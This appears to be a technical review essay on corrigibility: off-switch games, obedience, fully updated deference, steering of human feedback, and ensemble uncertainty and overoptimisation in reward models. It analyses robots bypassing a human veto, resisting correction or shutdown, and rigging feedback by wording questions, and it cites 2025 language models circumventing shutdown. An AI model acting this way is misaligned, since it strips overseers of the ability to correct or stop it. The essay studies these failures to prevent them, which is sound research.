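A person with an off switch can correct a machine without waiting for it to ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a robot would leave that switch working. The robot is considering an action with an unknown reward U for the person. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait while the person decides. If the person knows U and chooses rationally, waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. The robot's incentive to wait is therefore

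$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(U, 0)\big] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\big)$$

This is the value of information again, for a question about whether U is positive. When the robot expects the action to be good, Δ is the expected harm that the person's veto would prevent. For a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive works out as

$$\Delta = \sigma\, \varphi\!\left(\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}\right) - |\mu|\, \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}\right)$$

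where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. The incentive is about 0.40σ when the mean is zero, 0.083σ when it is one standard deviation from zero and 0.0085σ when it is two. Overconfidence reduces it very quickly. If the mean is 1 and the correct spread is also 1, a robot that believes the spread is a third as large has about 1/650 of the incentive it should have.

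The incentive to wait is never negative, so even a very overconfident robot would wait if waiting were free and the person never erred. Neither condition is realistic. A later paper on the game by Garber and colleagues credits Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the game's main results require human feedback to be free. A robot whose mean estimate of an action's utility is two standard deviations above zero will bypass the person as soon as waiting lowers expected utility by more than 0.0085σ.

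For a person who sometimes errs, and a robot with a normal belief, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\pi'(U)\big] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the variance of the robot's belief about U multiplied by a measure of how strongly the person's decision responds to U. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose from an override that had nothing to do with U. If the variance is zero, only this loss remains, so a robot that is certain about U will bypass anyone who might make a mistake.

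A learner that is sure of the goal should sometimes act without deferring to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car has good reason to be sure of the goal and the toddler can't judge the driving. The same formula gives a bad result when the certainty is unjustified. Suppose the disk assistant proposes to delete everything old, the owner can veto this and makes the right decision 95% of the time, and leaving the disk alone is worth 0. With a calibrated probability of 0.6 that the owner wants the deletion, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 5.3 and going ahead is worth −2. An assistant with an inflated probability of 0.983 calculates 9.3 for waiting and 9.5 for going ahead. It deletes the files without waiting because the owner could wrongly veto the deletion, and this gives up 7.3 in true expected reward.

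Developers can't solve the problem of premature certainty by making a robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer whose robot gets a noisy reading of each customer's preferences. The robot was most useful when the spread of its beliefs matched that of the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

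In the original off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given from the start. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats that uncertainty as a random draw by Nature and extends the analysis to other beliefs and to irrational people. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object that the irrational person in that analysis tries to minimise their own utility and that the robot never learns from preferences. In their version, the robot learns from the person's choices with standard machine learning models. They prove that if the person is boundedly rational, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about the person's utility. A model that outputs a single estimate doesn't do this.

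### When obedience stops paying

An off switch only gives the person a veto. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives the robot an order at every step, and the robot may follow or ignore it. The robot infers the person's reward weights from the orders, then takes the action that looks best given those weights.

The optimal robot acts on the posterior mean of its reward estimate, and on average it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys. If the person never errs, the latest order is always best under that estimate, so the robot obeys. If the person sometimes errs, the robot gradually learns to tell good orders from bad ones. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, its obedience fell as its reward estimate improved, until it followed only optimal orders. This disobedience is justified because the robot's model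 is correct and it has seen enough orders.

Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model of the person's preferences is missing features disobeys too often and may do worse than a blindly obedient one. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the second action strictly better than both of the others, so the robot treats an order to take it as a mistake. But the order is sensible if the second action has a third feature that the person likes and the robot's model leaves out. Irrelevant extra features give the robot more ways to make sense of an order, so a robot with them obeyed more than it needed to, but it still ended up doing as well as possible.

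Milli and colleagues also make a case for a point estimate. If the robot assumes the wrong rationality coefficient, the maximum-likelihood weights change in size but not in direction, so the robot chooses the same action. The posterior mean can lead to a different action, because the coefficient determines how heavily the orders count against the prior. The maximum-likelihood robot is also at least as likely as any other robot of this kind to follow the person's first order, but it does this by treating one order as nearly conclusive. If the size of the weights has no limit, the estimate after one order doesn't exist, because larger weights always make the order more probable. This overconfidence happens to favour the person, but it wouldn't help a robot decide whether a question is worth asking.

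The result about the robot's first order also provides a test for missing features. The robot obeys ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. If the actions differ too often, the robot's features probably can't explain what the person wants, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

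### Acting alone on private information

So far the person has known everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption, and their first example happens to be about deleting files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The assistant's code is equally likely to be compatible with only the older version or only the newer one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, while not running it is worth 0:

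| User's version | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user learns nothing about the code from its waiting. A user with version 1.0 would get −1 on average from running the code and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 would get 2 on average and accepts. The expected payoff is 1. It rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs older code immediately and waits only with newer code, because the user can then infer that the code is newer when the assistant waits.

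Here the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational user even though its probabilities are correct, so failing to defer doesn't prove that an assistant became certain too early. The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the user which code it has written, because the user can then refuse both harmful combinations, and always waiting yields 2.

Partly improving the user's information can make the assistant defer less, even when the user gains from it. Garber and colleagues construct a variant with three versions of the operating system. When the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always waits, and the payoff is 1. When the user sees the full number, the best joint plan has the assistant run one type of code without asking, and the payoff rises to 4/3.

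Garber and colleagues' calculation assumes that both sides share the same payoffs. They warn that these payoffs may not capture everything people want, so a plan that maximises them can still be undesirable.

### Being uncertain about the wrong thing

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when that assumption fails. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, and the alternative is worth 1. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In one robot in ten, a programming error flips the sign of the θ term, so the robot calculates the action's value as 2 + 52θ.

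The faulty robot has the correct prior on θ and is uncertain about it. But it values the action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so no order can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person gets −50. Even with ideal orders, the game is worth about −1.05 on average. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates no benefit from following it.

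The learner is uncertain about θ, but the error lies in something it treats as certain. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a disagreement over whether it is a useful feature or a bug for a robot to treat a shutdown command only as evidence. Both sides can be right, because the theorems that favour such robots assume a correct posterior.

Carey also showed that a robot can pass the test of Milli and colleagues and still act badly. Suppose the robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the person always picks the good one. The robot predicts the person's choices perfectly, passes the test, and then carries out the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot never shuts down. Carey's preferred safeguard is a small, separately verified module that can stop the system even when the reward model is wrong. In the example, hard-coding the robot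 to obey a shutdown command raises the expected payoff to 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid the situations in which the command works.

Even without a bug, deference that depends on uncertainty may not last. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this objection. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as the reply of Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to Russell's research group. Suppose the disk owner offers to take over and do the job by hand. The owner knows which files matter but works slowly, so the result is worth 8 under either hypothesis. If the assistant's only alternative is to act on its mean reward, which is 6.6, it should hand over. But if it can avoid being switched off, learn which hypothesis is true and then act, it expects 9 and prefers to do that.

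If the assistant learns the correct reward, it is justified in no longer deferring, and its owner is better off too. But all the available evidence could lead it to the wrong reward, which Arbital argues is likely for any prior that anyone knows how to write down. Once no observation could teach the assistant anything more, it averages over whatever uncertainty remains and behaves as if it had one fixed reward function. It would then resist correction like any other system with a wrong goal. A sufficiently capable assistant could foresee this and start resisting before it had finished learning.

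A designer could keep the system uncertain by having it believe that observing people can't resolve its uncertainty, but it would then have no reason to treat someone reaching for the off switch as informative. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the danger of misplaced certainty with a system that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. Such a system might sincerely ask many questions without ever asking whether people want paperclips.

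Uncertainty is still useful despite this objection, because a learner with a good model defers while the person knows more than it does, and that may prevent many mistakes. But when the learner stops deferring depends on its own model, so its deference is least reliable when people most need it. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) goes further and argues that it is a mistake to assume people have a utility function at all. On that view, the danger begins when a system's representation of human values stops being open to revision, which is close to what happens when a learner has fully updated.

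Some researchers therefore give deference a separate priority. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses five objectives, weighted so that deferring to people outranks usefulness. He proves that the best policy in a one-round off-switch game is then always to wait, whatever the two sides know. An inflated posterior can't remove this incentive, because the incentive doesn't depend on uncertainty about the reward. However, always waiting in the file deletion game yields 1 instead of 7/4 unless the assistant also tells the user what code it has. Nayebi also shows that deference alone doesn't guarantee good outcomes, because the person must also use the switch well.

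Benavoli and colleagues similarly propose giving a shutdown instruction strict priority over the task. They cite experiments in which language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Those results show that models can resist shutdown in practice, but not that certainty about human preferences was the cause, since the experiments didn't measure the models' beliefs about those preferences.

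### Learners that choose their questions

Learners that choose their own questions provide more direct evidence of how a posterior is useful. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses value at risk to choose questions, a measure Brown and Niekum had earlier used to judge policies. The robot plans with the most probable reward, then asks the expert what to do in the state where the 95th percentile of the plan's loss under the posterior is highest. It updates the posterior with the answer and repeats until that percentile is below a chosen threshold in every state.

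This rule directs the robot's questions to uncertainty that affects its plan. In a small grid world, cells came in four colours with unknown rewards, and the robot had seen one demonstration. Under an earlier method, the robot asks wherever it is least sure of the expert's action, and its second question was about a state next to a blue cell. It couldn't avoid blue from there, so knowing blue's reward would hardly have improved its plan. The risk-aware robot asked about a state next to a yellow cell, where the answer could change its route.

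On 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, the risk-aware method reduced the loss faster than the earlier method or random questions did. In a second test, the robot showed the expert a path and asked which parts were good or bad. A method that chose paths to gain the most information learned more from each question in this test, but it took 866 seconds per question, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-aware method. In a driving simulator, when the initial demonstrations covered more situations, the risk-aware robot asked about rarer ones.

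The robot acts on a point estimate throughout, and the posterior is useful because it shows where that estimate could lead to a loss. If the robot had kept only the most probable reward, it would have calculated a loss of zero everywhere and asked nothing. The stopping rule has the same weakness as the disk assistant's threshold of 29/30. If the posterior is too narrow, the robot stops asking too soon. Brown and colleagues describe the rule as a way for a robot to determine when it can safely perform a task, but this is true only if the robot's model of the demonstrator is good enough.

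A learner can also choose questions without assigning probabilities. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), Regan and Boutilier keep a range of possible values for each reward and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. They ask whether a reward lies above or below a given value, choosing questions that should reduce that regret. They found this could produce near-optimal policies without determining the whole reward function. Counting a remark ten times wouldn't narrow such a range any further than counting it once, but a single wrong answer could permanently exclude the true value.

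These learners separate asking from acting, while an assistance game combines them. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows, and the machine has to help while it learns. It may ask, watch, or start on the parts of the job that every plausible goal has in common. Planning is computationally hard because the machine has to consider everything it might learn later.

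In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues created a game in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, in which an assistant helps a person build a structure without being told what it is. The person could have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. The method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network also predicts the person's next actions and the reward, so the search can take the assistant's uncertainty into account. The trained assistant did better than assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without such a search. In a study with real people, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings.

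AssistanceZero shows that a system can keep its uncertainty while planning a fairly complex task. It is weaker evidence of how much that uncertainty helps, because the methods it was compared with also differed in other ways. A cleaner test would run the same search with only the most probable goal at each step and measure how much worse the assistant did.

### Steering the answers

Asking is safe only if the answer depends on what the person wants, but a learner that acts while it is still learning can also affect the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal a parent recommends. Banking would earn a reward of 10 by the banker's standard, and medicine would earn 1 by the doctor's.

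If the parents agree, the child learns the same thing from either of them. But suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother then leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father to a reward of 1, so the child asks the mother. The child has picked the easier goal without learning anything. The child can even choose an option that is worse under each goal taken separately. If asking the mother reduced the reward by 2 under both goals, the child would still ask her, because 8 is more than 1.

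Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if no policy can change the reward function that the learner expects, on average, to end up with. For an unriggable process and any policy π, starting from a history h,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,\bar r_{\text{final}} \mid h\,\big] = \bar r(h)$$

where r̄ is the average of the reward functions, weighted by the probabilities that the process assigns them. Honest Bayesian learning has this property. Before the disk assistant asks its question, it expects to end up certain of H1 with probability 0.6 and certain of H2 with probability 0.4, so its average belief stays where it was.

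An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent's reward is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. To rule this out, Armstrong and colleagues use a stronger condition, under which the true reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change.

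The disk assistant has no reason to steer the owner, because the best reward is 10 under both hypotheses. Suppose the best reward under H2 were 6, from either the careful or the middle action. An honest question would then yield an expected reward of 7.4 after the deduction for asking. If the assistant could word the question so that a busy owner always agreed to delete everything, and treated that agreement as proof of what the owner wanted, it would expect 9, but the true expected reward would be −3.

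A better model of the owner's answer prevents this. If the assistant knew that its wording would produce the same reply under both hypotheses, it would learn nothing from the reply and leave H1 at 0.6. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studied this problem in agents that influence which values they will come to hold. It is a particular concern when people give feedback while a system is being optimised, because the system can then optimise their feedback too. When the assistant's wording determines the reply, the resulting posterior can look exactly like one narrowed by evidence, because in both cases the assistant asked, the owner answered, and the probability of H1 went to 1.

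## Does disagreement within an ensemble measure real uncertainty?

A learner that chooses its own questions needs a usable estimate of its uncertainty. For large reward models, researchers usually replace the exact posterior with the spread between the rewards that members of an ensemble give the same response. How closely this spread approximates the posterior depends on what differs between the members and what they share.

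### Several rewards from one dataset

The most direct method is to fine-tune several complete reward models. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, started each model from the same pretrained language model, gave it a new random final layer, and trained all its weights on human comparisons. For each model they picked about half of the comparisons at random, counted those twice and ignored the rest. The spread between the models' rewards then shows how much the learned reward would change with a different sample of comparisons. If the model of human choice is right and there are plenty of data, this spread is about as wide as the posterior. It leaves out uncertainty about anything the reward models inherit from the shared pretrained model.

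Training many complete models takes a lot of compute, so most methods vary only a small part of one model. *RewardUQ* compares four such designs. One trains 20 "heads", small networks that turn the pretrained model's representation of a response into a reward. Each head's random starting weights act like a separate draw from the prior. A penalty keeps the head near those weights, so the heads can still differ where the data don't determine the reward. Another trains eight adapters, small sets of extra weights spread through a frozen network. Unlike the heads, adapters can change how the network represents a response, but eight of them approximate a posterior only roughly.

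Dropout needs only one trained model. The system sets random parts of the representation to zero, computes the reward, and repeats this 20 times. The resulting rewards can be treated as samples from an approximate posterior, but the developer chooses how much to drop, and if that rate is fixed, the spread of the rewards need not shrink as data accumulate. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) cites earlier work in which dropout approximated the posterior poorly.

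The fourth design fits a single linear final layer and puts a bell curve around its weights, a technique known as the Laplace approximation. The standard deviation of a response's reward is then

$$u(x, y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1 - p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top$$

Here z is the representation of the response, dᵢ is the difference between the two representations in comparison i, pᵢ is the predicted probability of the observed choice, and λ comes from the prior. A response's reward is uncertain if its features rarely differed between the compared responses. To save computation, *RewardUQ* replaces each factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) with 1. The factor is at most 1/4, so the replacement at least halves the standard deviation where the data outweigh the prior.

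Heads and linear layers don't capture uncertainty about the representation they use. If the network represented archiving a file and deleting it identically, every head would give the two actions equal rewards, so the heads would agree that neither is better, however little evidence there was.

Zhou and Biyik let all of the network's weights vary, but only along a few directions in weight space. They find these directions from the path the weights took in an initial round of training, and update a bell curve over them after each answer. Their method does not represent uncertainty in any other direction.

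A single network can also output its own uncertainty. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put N example comparisons in the prompt and train a network to output a distribution over the probability that people will prefer one response to another. The distribution has a mean and a concentration, which is higher when the network is more confident. With the uniform prior they use, the concentration that minimises their training loss is 2 + N/λ, where λ is a constant they choose. With λ = 0.5, that is 4 for one example and 34 for sixteen, however relevant the examples are to the new question. The trained network may depart from this optimum, but the loss rewards confidence that follows the number of examples more than confidence that reflects gaps in the evidence.

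The spread among members also depends on which quantity a developer compares. Suppose one member scores two responses 5 and 4, and another scores them 1 and 0. The members differ by 4 on each response but agree that the first response is better by 1. The choice data don't fix the zero point of the rewards, so *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each head's rewards centred near zero. Comparing the members' predicted choice probabilities avoids the problem altogether.

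### Error that every member shares

Even with a common zero point, disagreement reveals only part of an ensemble's error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the score that member j gives a response as q + eⱼ, where q is the response's true quality and eⱼ is the member's error. Suppose there are J members, each error has mean zero and variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, so the error of the ensemble's mean score has variance

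$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

Let D be the disagreement, the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. The true quality q cancels out of these distances, and so does any error that all the members make. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2 - \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1 - \rho)$$

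The two quantities always add up to σ². With five members and ρ = 0.5, the mean's error has a variance of 0.6σ², the same as the mean of about 1.7 independent models. An ensemble of J members is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. This approaches 1/ρ as J grows, so with ρ = 0.5 an ensemble of any size is equivalent to fewer than 2 independent models.

| Correlation between errors (J = 5) | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Worth in independent models |
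|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20σ² | 0.80σ² | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60σ² | 0.40σ² | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92σ² | 0.08σ² | 1.1 |

Among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one that disagrees least has the least accurate mean. But even an ideal ensemble has some shared error. If the members are perfect samples from a calibrated posterior, the true reward behaves like one more independent draw from it. Each member's error is its own draw minus the true one. The true draw is common to all the errors and accounts for half of each error's variance, so ρ = 0.5. Disagreement therefore measures the uncertainty correctly in the middle row, as long as the developer treats the members as samples from a posterior. A developer who treated them as five independent measurements would estimate the variance of the mean's error at 0.1σ², a sixth of its real value. At ρ = 0.9, the disagreement is far too small under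 either interpretation.

The members' scores can't show which row of the table applies. In Afrin and Shihab's proof, h is any function of the response that averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Replacing the true quality q with q + h and every error eⱼ with eⱼ − h leaves every score unchanged, because each score is the sum of quality and error. The disagreement and anything else computed from the scores also stay the same, but the error of the mean score changes by −h.

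Suppose five reward models all score deleting everything on the full disk 3 units above the middle action. Deleting everything may really be 3 units better. Or all five models may fail to account for precious files, and deleting everything may be 8.6 units worse, as it is on average in the disk example. The models give the same scores in both cases, and adding a hundred more with the same omission would not help distinguish them.

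Shared error therefore has to be measured against something outside the ensemble, which will have errors too. If an outside judge's errors are independent of the members' errors and have variance τ², comparing every member with that judge adds τ² to each variance and covariance, as a shared error would. With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.5 and τ² = 0.5, five members would seem equivalent to 1.4 independent models instead of 1.7. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges remove this distortion if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the members' errors, but this is hard to arrange. The scores of two judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

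In their audit of real models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. The variance of the mean's error was therefore about twice the disagreement, compared with 1.67 times for four ideal posterior samples. This suggests that the disagreement was only slightly too small on average. But the audit judged the panel against another reward model. Noise in that model would make the panel look worse than it was, while errors the two shared would make it look better.

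### Disagreement and error in 2022

To be useful for choosing questions, disagreement must be larger where the errors are larger, not just the right size on average. Gleave and Irving tested this on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model with 417 million parameters on 4,096 comparisons chosen from about 93,000. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random and obtained the human answer to one of them. Picking the comparison on which the ensemble members disagreed most did no better than picking at random, and neither did two other selection rules.

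To find the reason, they used a model trained on all the human data to supply artificial answers. They therefore knew the exact probability of each answer and could measure the ensemble's error on every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, so even in the larger ensemble disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's predicted probabilities were still well calibrated, but they don't show whether the uncertainty comes from noisy judgements or from gaps in the evidence.

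Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Staying close to that model lets a reward model learn from few comparisons, so they thought there was a tradeoff between accuracy and useful disagreement. They note that Christiano and colleagues found that choosing clips by disagreement helped in about three quarters of their robot and Atari tasks, where the networks did not share pretraining.

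A correlation of 0.36 is weaker evidence against ensembles than it looks, because even a perfect estimate of uncertainty predicts only the typical size of an error, not the size of each one. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with exactly the standard deviations the model predicts, and these typically vary by a factor of two between comparisons. The correlation between predicted variance and squared error, both on a log scale, would then be about 0.53. If the standard deviations varied by a factor of 1.5, it would be about 0.34. The failure to choose better questions is also ambiguous, since random choice may be hard to beat when all the comparisons concern short summaries. And if the human judges shared a bias, the model that supplied the answers would have learned it too, so this test would not have counted the bias as an error.

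### Choosing comparisons by disagreement

Later experiments have had much more success. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a nine-billion-parameter language model while its reward model was still learning. The reward model had 100 extra heads, each the sum of a fixed random network and a trainable one. Training adjusts the trainable network to compensate for the random one on familiar responses, but the differences between the random networks remain on unfamiliar responses, so the heads disagree there.

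For each prompt, the system wrote sixteen responses and asked for a choice between the two on which the heads' predicted choice probabilities varied most. One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The heads agreed most about two slightly different wordings of "positive", and disagreed most about a pair in which one response was "positive" and the other "neutral". With fewer than 20,000 choices, the system did as well as a conventional one with 200,000.

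Disagreement explains only part of that tenfold saving. The conventional system collected all its comparisons before training the language model, and the new one also used an adjustment that kept training stable. In a fairer comparison, the system guided by disagreement still did better than a similar system that learned continuously but asked about two of the sixteen responses at random. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but they get this figure by extending fitted curves far beyond their data.

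*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from 30 language models and used an ensemble of heads to decide which pair to compare for each prompt. It matched or beat standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the comparisons. Its best rules selected pairs in which one response was probably much better than the other, and they beat a rule that chose the most uncertain pair. The most uncertain comparison therefore isn't always the most useful for training. In simulated control tasks, Zhou and Biyik's method needed no more comparisons than four other ways of estimating uncertainty and was at least as well calibrated.

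These successes are compatible with a large shared error. To choose a question, a learner only needs to rank the options. If ρ is the same for every pair of responses, disagreement is a fixed fraction of the total error, so both give the same ranking. To decide whether to stop asking, the learner also needs to know how large the error is. The experiments also can't reveal every shared error. Asghari and colleagues used one large reward model both to answer the questions and to score the results, so an ensemble that learned that model's mistakes would not score lower for them. Melikidze and colleagues used a language model in place of human judges.

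No experiment has isolated why disagreement failed in 2022 and worked in 2026. The heads with fixed random parts may have differed from one another in more useful ways. Asghari and colleagues also let the system choose among new responses, whereas Gleave and Irving used a fixed collection. Gleave and Irving had warned that this might hide the benefit.

### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ* compared its four designs without using them to choose data. The researchers trained them on three sets of comparisons, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested them on RewardBench, a public collection of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. The starting models were either general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or reward models with up to 8 billion parameters that other developers had already trained on about 26 million pairs.

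Each method gave every response an interval of plausible rewards. A prediction counted as confident if the two responses' intervals didn't overlap. The main score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises confidence in wrong ones:

$$\mathrm{RS} = \frac{CT}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2T}$$

T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident in 40 of its correct predictions and 5 of its wrong ones. Its score is 40/84 − 5/36, or about 0.34. The confident mistakes come closest to revealing shared error, because the method reported low uncertainty for predictions that an outside label contradicts.

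The linear layer with a Gaussian distribution scored highest in most settings, but the heads beat it on the smallest dataset. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Heads and linear layers benefited greatly from starting with a trained reward model, as expected of methods that rely on a fixed representation. Adapters and dropout depended less on the starting model.

The scores improved less and less as the models grew. The researchers attribute this to greater overconfidence in larger models, but their other results make that less clear. The smaller models were usually unsure, but their few confident predictions were slightly overconfident. The clearest problem at large scale appeared in a single case, a general model with 32 billion parameters, where the heads' intervals became much less reliable.

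The separate test of the intervals' calibration is lenient, because it penalises only upper limits on the choice probability that are too low and lower limits that are too high. A method that gave limits of 0 and 1 for every comparison would pass perfectly. The main score corrects for this by giving such a method zero, since it is never confident. *RewardUQ* deliberately did not train language models against any of these rewards, so its ranking shows how the methods do on existing responses, but not on responses that a language model has learned to write because they score well.

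### Training members to differ

Gleave and Irving proposed pretraining several language models, so that ensemble members would differ in more than their final training. Afrin and Shihab cite evidence that differences introduced before fine-tuning help more than those introduced during it. But pretraining takes by far the most compute of any stage, so other researchers have looked for ways to vary members that share one pretrained model.

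Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, train a set of adapters together, with a loss that lets them divide up the data. For M adapters, where adapter i gives the observed answer a probability of pᵢ, the loss on one example is

$$\ell_\alpha = -\frac{1}{\alpha} \log\left(\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^{\,\alpha}\right)$$

As α approaches 0, this becomes the average of the adapters' separate log scores, so each adapter must fit all the data. At α = 1, only the combined forecast is scored, as in stacking. For any α above 0, an example has more influence on the adapters that already fit it well, so adapters gradually specialize in the examples they fit best.

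In their example, a generalist gives each of two observations a probability of 0.3. One specialist gives the first 0.9 and the second 0.01, and another specialist does the reverse. Judged separately, the generalist gives the two observations a joint probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, ten times the 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 from either specialist. But an equal mixture of the specialists gives each observation about 0.46, which is higher than the generalist's 0.3. The loss favours the specialists when α is above about 0.56.

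Specialists are useful only if no single model fits the data. For one parameter, a small spread between members lowers the loss when α is greater than H/J, where H is again the curvature of the negative log-likelihood and J is the variance of its slope. If the model is correct, H equals J, and values of α below 1 don't favour any spread. In the earlier noisy-ratings example, the learner assumed a noise variance of 1 when the true variance was 4. H/J is then 1/4, so the members spread out when α is greater than 1/4.

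However, this spread isn't epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense. With α = 1 in the same example, the estimates of the best ensemble's members have a variance of 3, which exactly makes up for the missing noise. The variance would still be 3 after a million ratings, although by then the learner would know the average almost perfectly. In a reward model, such a lasting spread could be a useful sign that annotators disagree or that the model of their choices is wrong, but it would be a misleading guide to which questions more data could answer.

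Cordero-Encinar and colleagues tested their method on language models trained directly on preferences. They did not test it on separate reward models. They trained ten adapters for each of three language models and measured the variance across adapters in the rate of refusing a prompt. This variance can be at most 0.25.

| Model | Borderline prompts, α = 0 | Borderline prompts, α = 0.8 | Toxic prompts, α = 0 | Toxic prompts, α = 0.8 |
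|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.054 | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| Nemotron-3-8B | 0.060 | 0.141 | 0.047 | 0.046 |

The new loss roughly doubled the disagreement on borderline prompts, where the right answer is debatable, and barely changed it on toxic ones. The experiment didn't test whether the adapters disagree more on prompts where they are wrong.

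The method also needs conflicting examples. If only some annotators favour long answers, one adapter can specialise in their judgements while the others learn from the rest, and the adapters will disagree about a long, wrong answer. But nothing in the data makes them disagree if all the annotators favour long answers.

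## How much do ensembles reduce overoptimisation?

A language model trained on a reward model learns to write responses that score well, including those the reward model scores too highly. Overoptimisation happens when further training lowers the true reward while still raising the learned reward. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members make different errors, because one member's error then has less effect on the combined score.

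### Selecting for errors

The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-K selection, in which a language model writes K responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Each score is the response's true quality plus an error, so a response can win by being good or by having a large positive error. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances 1 and v, then on average only a fraction 1/(1 + v) of a score's distance above the mean is due to quality.

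When K = 16, the best response is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in quality. A single reward model whose errors have variance 1 selects a response with an average quality of 1.25 on the same scale. For five such models with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, v is 0.6 and the average quality is 1.40. Averaging the five models recovers 0.15 of the 0.52 lost to errors. Averaging a hundred would recover only 0.19, because the models share some of their errors.

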